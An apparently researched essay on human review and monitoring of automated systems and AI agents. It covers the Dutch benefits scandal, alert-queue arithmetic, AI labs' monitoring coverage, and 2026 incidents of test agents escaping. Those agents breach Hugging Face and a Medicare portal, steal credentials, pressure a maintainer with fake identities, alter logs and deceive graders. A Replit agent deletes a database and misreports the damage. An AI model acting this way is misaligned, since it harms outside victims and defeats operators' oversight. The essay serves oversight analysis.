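Some reasons for human review still hold even if routine reviewers catch few errors. In an appeal, unlike a routine check, the person affected has picked out the case and can supply facts the software didn't have. Wrong decisions are probably more common among appealed cases, so a reviewer has more errors to correct and fewer right decisions to overturn by mistake. European Union law gives platform workers, such as delivery riders, a right to have a person review decisions made by an algorithm. Appeals don't help people who don't know that software was involved or who can't wait for an answer.

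Accountability is a separate reason to have a person review AI recommendations. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of bias. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want an official to hear them and explain the decision, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. But review serves this purpose only if the official has the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues tie to moral responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that officials working under speed targets must be able to override the software without harming their careers. If these conditions aren't met, whoever set up the job that way is responsible.

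Reviewers can also serve as one safeguard among several. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from reliance on individuals to a system that monitors the combined decisions for bias and reviews the overrides. This is largely compatible with Green's position, because he objects mainly to policies that treat the reviewer as sufficient protection. For example, a bank that employs reviewers could also be required to show that its final decisions don't disadvantage Italians.

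### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score parents' childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, received no information about why the software had given a claim a high score.

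The authority stopped payments to many families and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and many fell into serious debt.

Green's first claim fits the case well. The official formally reviewed the file but couldn't tell whether a high score reflected a suspicious claim or a foreign passport. The review did not stop the discrimination, and it made the process look more careful than it was.

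The right of appeal failed for a different reason. Parents could object and go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit. Even an appeal judge with full access to the file could therefore confirm a ruinous demand. Accountability came late, but it extended beyond the caseworkers, contrary to what Green's argument might suggest. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

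The Netherlands also had several safeguards, including officials, courts and a national ombudsman who criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. Most people deciding individual cases worked under the same harsh repayment rule, so adding more of them would have changed little. Journalists and members of parliament brought about change by gathering many cases and challenging the rule itself.

Green's proposed review before adoption might have exposed the use of nationality, because the authority would have had to justify each factor publicly. It would not have changed the repayment rule, which applied whether software or an official had selected the family. Officials also started some of the harshest fraud investigations themselves, so banning the software would have left many of those parents in the same position.

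## Sorting alerts and deciding how many people are needed

In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials reviewed by hand only the claims that software had scored as most suspicious. Companies that run many AI agents choose what to review in much the same way, because nobody can read everything the agents do. Software records the agents' actions and flags some of them. People review the flagged actions, dismiss most of them and pass the serious ones to someone who can stop the agent or repair the damage.

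Harmful actions can be missed at every step. If the record covers 80% of actions, the check flags 90% of the harmful ones in the record, and reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged ones, then people catch about half of all harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7).

### Fifty agents and one reviewer

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The agents take 1,000 actions an hour, including one harmful action every ten hours on average. An automated check flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an average hour, it produces:

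- real alerts: 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.09
- false alarms: 999.9 × 0.01 = 10.0

Reviewers get about ten alerts an hour, and about 1 in 112 is real. The check correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, but there are 9,999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real alerts.

At five minutes each, the alerts take 50 minutes of every hour, which requires roughly one person's full attention. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. An employee works about 35 of those after holidays, illness and training, so the company needs about five people.

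| False alarm rate | Alerts per hour | Share that are real | Review time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1 in 556 | 250 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 112 | 50 minutes |
| 0.4% | 4.1 | 1 in 45 | 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1 in 12 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 1 minute |

The 0.4% row uses the false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. At a 5% rate, the company would need about 25 staff to keep five people on duty at once. Below 1%, staffing doesn't fall in proportion to the workload, because someone still has to be reachable overnight, even for five minutes of work an hour. The company can save money there only by giving reviewers other work or letting some alerts wait until morning.

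The false alarm rate determines almost all of the workload. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would add only about one alert every 111 hours. Making the agents safer would hardly reduce the workload. If only 1 action in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would still get ten alerts an hour, and only 1 in 1,112 would be real.

This job is hard for a person to do well. About 81 alerts arrive in an eight-hour shift, and in about half of shifts none of them are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the alerts were going unread.

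#### How long an alert waits

One reviewer has enough time for ten alerts an hour only if the alerts are evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and some take much longer than five minutes to review, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 26 minutes before anyone opens an alert. A second reviewer on duty would cut that to about one minute, although each would be busy less than half the time. If the false alarm rate rose to 1.2%, alerts would arrive faster than one person could review them, and the backlog would keep growing.

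The effect of a 26-minute wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it keeps working, the wait adds to the time needed to step in. If the check instead pauses the agent until a person answers, each agent in this example would stop for half an hour about once every five hours, losing roughly a tenth of its time. Users who lose that much time will want the check loosened or switched off.

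### Limits from industry, and what overload does

Chemical plants and refineries had to decide how many alarms one person can handle long before AI agents existed. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 both suggest limits for a control-room operator. About six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage over a long period. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, in which operators are likely to miss things.

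Ten alerts an hour would therefore be near the upper limit. But these standards define an alarm as an event that requires the operator to act, and they call for removing alarms that don't. A plant engineer would probably reject a stream in which 111 of 112 alerts need no action, whatever its rate. On the other hand, a control-room operator also has to run a plant, while an alert reviewer may have no other duties. The limits are a useful warning, but they aren't based on people reading AI agents' records.

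Averages also don't show sudden surges in alerts. If all 50 agents use the same model, an update or a broken tool can make many of them misbehave at once, and reviewers then get a month's worth of real alerts in an afternoon. Grouping alerts with the same cause into one case helps reviewers handle the surge.

Computer security teams are a closer comparison, since they also use software to search huge records for rare attacks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They cite a figure of 71% for burnout among staff in security operations centres. Burnout has other causes, such as night shifts, so that figure alone doesn't show that alerts cause it.

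A correct alert can fail to prevent harm if the people who review it don't act in time. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target flagged malware that thieves were using to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. Staff reviewed the activity but decided it didn't need immediate follow-up.

Reviewing an agent's decision can be harder than reviewing a security alert. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that if a bank's agent rejects a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. That takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts, and five minutes may be far too short.

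### How AI companies watch their own agents

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and all three have published accounts of how they monitor those agents.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work on its own for days. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. If it detects the model getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

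If the agent's own user reviews its flags, no central team has to read every one. But the user wants the work finished, and so has a reason to dismiss a warning about a risk to somebody else's systems.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. But one missed command would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill if it hadn't timed out. The low rating seems too generous to the monitor, since the timeout was luck. OpenAI also acknowledges that it made the first version deliberately cautious and is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false alarm rate.

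A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a larger system for training and testing. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

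Pausing when in doubt is a good rule because it leads an overworked reviewer who can't decide to err on the side of safety. But the two half-hours add up to an hour, longer than Knight Capital's failure lasted, so the system can limit only damage that builds up slowly.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as its Sol model, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. Since 7 August 2026, it has also covered every use of tools by the stronger Astra model. Earlier monitoring focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools.

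#### Google DeepMind

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype that reviews coding agents' records after they act and sends its findings to people. Google DeepMind ran it on a million coding tasks. Most flagged events occurred because an agent misread its instructions or was too eager to reach the user's goal, with no sign of hostile intent.

Alerts caused by an agent's mistakes are still real alerts, since an agent that deletes the wrong data by mistake does the same damage as one that means to. But the agent's intent affects who should get the alert. The agent's user can usually sort out a misunderstanding, while signs of deliberate evasion should go to a security team.

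Shah and Flynn name three measures that Google DeepMind tracks: the fraction of traffic monitored, the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught and the time to respond. These are sensible, but the announcement gives no values for them, and the list leaves out false alarms, which largely determine how many people the system needs. Google DeepMind plans to review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards and to block the most dangerous actions before they run.

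#### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail on coverage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the 186-page document, Claude models read different shares of the company's internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent programs | All |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | 5% |
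| Tool calls with a significant impact, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

For the first two rows, the monitor is given only the model's output, not the request that led to it. A further automated stage removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach Anthropic's researchers for manual review. The 50 agents in the example would generate about 1,700 alerts a week, so Anthropic's software makes nearly all the decisions. At half an hour per case, 50 cases would take 25 hours, less than one person's working week.

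At such low sampling rates, a monitor can easily miss suspicious activity. If an agent sends 100 suspicious requests and software samples each with a probability of 0.2%, the monitor has only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Even if it does, it will probably see just one, without the surrounding steps that might explain it. The blog reports that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating came from traffic sampled at this 0.2% rate. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it.

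In April, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. By the end of August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It had also added to its cybersecurity tests a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, it had generally checked only a sample of test records after the tests. The contents of Anthropic's February risk report list other layers of monitoring: informal monitoring by employees during ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes and general security monitoring.

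Anthropic's account of its training environments, the tasks on which it trains models, is the clearest evidence that human review can become the bottleneck. Automated checks flagged environments in which a model could cheat, and a person had to rule on each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. It stopped all changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

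It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Real problems were common here, so rarity can't fully explain those mistakes. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should help, but it will make each review take longer unless the checks become more precise.

An empty alert queue can also mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for nearly a year, turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests for outside contractors and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Reviewers received no alerts, just as they would have if there had been nothing to flag.

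### Paying for checks with computing power

A company can reduce its spending on staff by using more computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. That would be a noticeable expense for anyone running agents at a large scale.

Running a simple check on everything and a more intensive one only on whatever it flags can take much less computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this design to cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers, which look for forbidden content in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. Reading one output is a much smaller job than investigating hours of an agent's work, so Anthropic's figures don't show that OpenAI is wasting money.

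A second check also reduces the number of alerts. Suppose the company in the example adds one that clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real alerts. Reviewers then get about one alert an hour, and 1 in 13 is real. But the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, so the company misses a harmful action about every three days instead of every four. The second check is probably still worthwhile if it means people read the remaining alerts properly. The extra misses are easy to overlook, though, because reviewers never see the alerts it removes.

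At the largest scale, filtering is unavoidable. After discovering that its models had reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken more than 400 people a year, so Anthropic used its own models for the closer review. Even so, Anthropic did not find one January incident until August.

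Checking fewer actions reduces the computing and staff needed. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based more on engineering budgets than on risk. They suggest watching an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. If 80% of the actions in the example were reversible edits in an isolated environment and the company stopped checking them, alerts would fall from ten an hour to about two. The company would have to be right about which actions are safe, because its monitoring would no longer catch any it had misjudged.

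Restricting what agents can do makes monitoring more manageable, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't trigger alerts about misusing it. Some engineers would go further and rely on restrictions instead of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen reasonably reply that restrictions protect only against failures somebody predicted.

### How much review agents get, and what reliability costs

Most companies have much simpler agents than these three. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agent systems in use or in pilot trials, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Teams often deliberately limited their agents to fixed sequences of steps or read-only access.

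Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs for correctness, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The 74% is a share of respondents, not of the outputs that people read, and it includes checking during development. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. In some teams, the judge sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

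The survey relied on self-reports from 2025, largely from people in the researchers' professional networks. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so the survey is best read as describing a time when frequent human checks were normal, partly because the agents needed them.

How much checking an agent needs depends on more than how often it is right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a method for finding the least review that achieves a chosen level of reliability. An agent finishes a case and states its confidence. Cases above a threshold go through automatically, and the rest go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

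c × a + (1 − c) × h

where *c* is the share of cases accepted automatically, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose an agent is right in 80% of cases and human reviewers are right in 95%. If reviewers get a random 40% of cases, overall reliability is 86%. If they instead get the 40% the agent is least confident about, and the agent is right in 92% of the rest, reliability rises to 93.2%. But those cases are harder, and if reviewers get only 80% of them right, reliability drops to 87.2% and most of the benefit of sorting is lost.

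Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own:

| System | Accuracy alone | Human review needed for 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

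Over 10,000 audits, the slightly more accurate system would need 960 more human reviews, so a company that chose by benchmark score would have picked the system that takes more work to supervise.

The method sets the threshold on one group of cases and tests it on another. It accepts the arrangement only if the lower end of the statistical range meets the target, which guards against a threshold that passes by chance. In the clinical study, however, the reviewers' success rate was an assumption. The method can calculate the lowest success rate at which an arrangement would still qualify, and a hospital should compare that figure with the measured performance of its own staff. A target of 76% also allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong, so these amounts of review provide fairly little reliability.

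### When the check shares the agent's blind spots

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. Models from the same company learn from similar data and training, so whatever led an agent to make a mistake may also lead the model monitoring it to accept that mistake. If so, a check that detects 90% of errors in general could detect far fewer of this agent's errors. Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that its check had missed.

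Even a similar model may do better as an independent judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. The researchers conclude that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have detected most of the failures.

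The researchers didn't run a judge, so that conclusion is about what one could have seen. They also used a Claude model to annotate the runs, so they would tend to miss any error that such models can't recognise. Still, the study suggests that many failures happen because agents continue without reviewing their earlier steps, and that a separate checker can avoid this even if it is no more capable than the agent.

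Companies can also use monitors that work differently from the agent. OpenAI's first-stage detectors read the model's internal activity instead of its words, so a persuasive explanation may have less effect on them. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers allows monitors that follow fixed rules. A rule that blocks all internet connections doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the agent's intentions, but fixed rules work only for harms that somebody can describe in advance.

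Another remedy is to have people review a sample of the work the check passed, as some of the interviewed teams did with confident answers. This works well when errors are common. In the example with 50 agents, only about 1 in 99,000 unflagged actions is harmful, so a person who read 50 of them a week would find a harmful one roughly every 38 years. To learn what a check misses when harm is that rare, a company has to plant harmful actions. These must include mistakes the agent's own model tends to make, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

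## Noticing and stopping an AI system that acts outside its limits

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators do not or cannot stop it promptly. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were running had acted against outside people and organisations, though nobody had intended them to attack real targets. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, with the usual safeguards switched off so that testers could see what the models could do.

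### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident in August.

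Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) are also first-hand accounts. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The Press Trust of India reported on the September training run in the last row.

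| Incident | When agents acted | Who noticed | Time until the operator knew | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, reading old records on 23 and 24 July | About three months for the earliest | Stopped all cyber tests on 23 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, reading old records, by 12 August | Up to eight weeks | Emailed the Australian agency on 10 September |
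| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days | Began stopping the test on 19 July and traced the attack on 20 July |
| AISI's cyber test | 25 to 28 July | An outside software maintainer, and AISI on 28 July | Up to three days | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI | Five days at most | Stopped the run |

Anthropic had evidence of the breaches in its records for months, but it began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It then found all three breaches within two days. It searched 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a breach. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

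Most of the victims didn't notice either. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face did notice and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. But it did not know who was behind the attack and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

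AISI responded quickly once it had an alert, but the alert came from its general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and the agents had been breaking their limits for up to three days when the alert came.

The table can't show the typical delay, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. Any still undiscovered have already gone unnoticed for longer.

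### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had noticed its agents misbehaving at least three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that its agents were leaving one another messages on a server meant for distributing software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

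On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought that server down. Responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

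Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert is the clearest example, because it came two weeks before the break-in. Software had detected the activity and people had investigated it. Somebody could have ended the test at that point, but nobody decided to.

That decision had understandable reasons. Hacking looks less alarming in a test of hacking than elsewhere, and OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. But stopping the test would only have wasted some computing and delayed a result, while letting it continue gave the agents another week on a server they had already taken over.

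Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a software fault and repaired the server without establishing why the agents kept attacking it. OpenAI later found that many of ExploitGym's tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task had a strong reason to look for another way to pass, and they still had that reason when the tests resumed.

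Under OpenAI's newer rule, when an alert is serious enough to page staff, they pause the activity if they can't quickly rule out a real problem. The alert on 27 June was true, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had been rated that serious. But OpenAI is still deciding which behaviours count, and a scan of an internal network during a hacking test could easily have received a low rating.

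OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this attack in detail, and new monitoring tends to do well on the incident that prompted it. Even then, the alert would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the test.

### A maintainer who said no

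The best example of human detection in these incidents came from outside the organisation running the test. In AISI's evaluation, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer (the person who decides what goes into the software) to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

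The maintainer had several advantages over OpenAI's on-call staff. According to Red Sky Alliance, a security firm, GitHub holds its automated checks on a first-time contributor's code until a maintainer approves them. This gave the maintainer time to read the proposal. The maintainer also knew the project and had clear authority to reject changes. Most importantly, doing nothing kept the malicious code out, whereas the agents carried on when OpenAI's staff did nothing on 27 June.

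One success can't show how often maintainers catch such code, and the earlier evidence on approval prompts suggests that many people would have let it through. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more patient agent with a better disguise might have succeeded.

The moderators of DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, noticed OpenAI's agents and could delete their messages, but had no control over the agents themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used the site as a message board for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so a well-publicised way to report a runaway agent to the company might have ended the problem much sooner.

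### Telling the victims

An operator that discovers a breach still needs to tell the victim, because only the victim can repair its own systems. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

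The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia's security team first saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the reported weakness after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Nobody at the agency had read about the break-in until about 12 weeks after it happened.

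The damage appears to have been limited. The agent viewed non-public statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But the agency couldn't start fixing the weakness until it knew about it, and a criminal could have found it in the meantime.

OpenAI's four-week delay seems hard to justify, although it needed some time to check its findings because its review covered billions of runs and a false report would have wasted the agency's time. Anthropic identified its three breaches by 24 July and notified the victims on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one when it published its account. An operator could send a short warning within a day or two, by phone to a named security official if possible, and supply the evidence later.

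Quick contact also helps the operator understand its own incident. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, but neither company could easily have made the connection alone.

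### What it takes to stop an agent

A person who decides to stop an agent needs the authority to do it immediately. AISI's evaluation team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert and ended every run within an hour. OpenAI now lets the staff it pages end an experiment themselves, and it is clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the July restart happened before anyone understood the problem.

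The control also has to work when the agent doesn't follow instructions. The safety researcher's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" was the wrong kind of control because it only gives the model more text to take into account. A reliable stop acts on something outside the model, for instance by ending the program that runs the agent or disconnecting it from the network, so that the agent's next request has no effect, whatever the model outputs.

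OpenAI had such controls on 19 July but used them slowly. The following events come from its timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some belonging to the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
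| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

The agents did all of this damage in the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown. Responders presumably spent much of that time working out what the alert meant. A temporary network block at 12:03 might have prevented most of the damage, and they could have lifted the block if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

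A stop must also reach every copy of the system. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload, but such a tool could miss anything absent from the company's list of what is running.

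#### Credentials

Ending an agent's program doesn't cancel the passwords and keys it has collected. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They could create new administrator credentials at any time, so deleting accounts one by one would not have kept them out. Responders had to replace the stolen key and remove the 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

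If an operator gives each agent its own short-lived credentials, a responder can revoke a suspicious agent's access before deciding whether to stop everything. OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for the software server, which made it harder to cut off one agent without interrupting the others.

#### Fallback and recovery

Stopping an agent that pays suppliers or answers patients' messages can cause harm, unlike stopping a test that nobody depends on, so the operator needs a fallback. Staff might take over urgent payments, or the agent might keep preparing payments but lose the ability to send them. Without a fallback, the person on duty has good reason to hesitate while the agent keeps acting.

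An operator also needs a way to restore what the agent damaged. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. People recovering from an agent's mistake should test the backup themselves rather than rely on the agent's account of the damage.

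According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered from the attack by closing the two weaknesses that had let agents run code, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. It also reconstructed a timeline of around 17,600 events. AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed the logs with an openly available model on its own computers. An organisation that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

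A developer can recover from some faults in a model's training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that it was learning to fool its training process. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic noticed the problem within days, so it was able to return to a saved version from before the behaviour appeared, change the training tasks and continue.

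### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an automated check can search that reasoning for signs of a plan to break the rules. The check can alert people before the model has done anything harmful, which gives them more time to respond than an alert raised after the damage.

The Hugging Face attack supports checking agents' reasoning. OpenAI found that when its models tried to deceive the software grading their work, they were highly explicit about it in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that agents acknowledged the attack was outside their assigned task before joining it. A check of those passages could easily have detected the behavior.

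But this evidence may not remain available. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers can also make this reasoning less reliable by accident. Anthropic found that, in a fraction of its training runs, it had rewarded or penalised models based partly on their written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because a model trained that way might learn to hide what it is doing.

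If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, the check will raise fewer alerts, and its operators could mistake this for better behaviour. They therefore need a second source of evidence. The alerts that led people to investigate on 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 28 July all came late, but they came from ordinary monitoring of networks, accounts and servers, which did not depend on what the agents wrote.

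Monitors also need records that agents can't edit. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the records they assessed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate copy. Outside investigators should receive that copy too.

### Automatic containment, pauses and outside evaluators

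People disagree about which of the companies' responses to these incidents should come first. The timing of the Hugging Face attack favours automatic containment. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials where other agents could use them. That is less than the half-hour in which OpenAI now aims to send an alert, so people could have prevented this step only by acting on an earlier warning.

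Anthropic's new check for cyber tests blocks an escape attempt before alerting a person, who can then investigate without having to hurry to stop the escape. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly, so the agent would no longer keep running when staff miss a page.

Even a fast response can come too late, however. During one of Anthropic's breaches, an agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Automatic containment can also miss new kinds of behaviour, and it will sometimes stop legitimate work. In a test, a mistaken stop does little harm, so operators can make the check strict. It is harder to decide how strict to be with an agent that customers rely on.

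Developers can also pause risky work until monitoring improves. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training tasks. It resumed most of them after adding new checks, but kept some paused until a person could review them. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI went further in response to the 20 September incident, pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

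Pausing a test removes the immediate danger and gives people time to find the cause. But companies use these tests to discover what a model can do before they release it, so a company that stops testing but keeps developing the model could end up knowing less about the risk. The pause should therefore cover the development work that creates the danger as well as the test that exposed it, and the company should set conditions for restarting. OpenAI's two-day break in early July had little effect because it ended before staff had dealt with the cause of the agents' behaviour.

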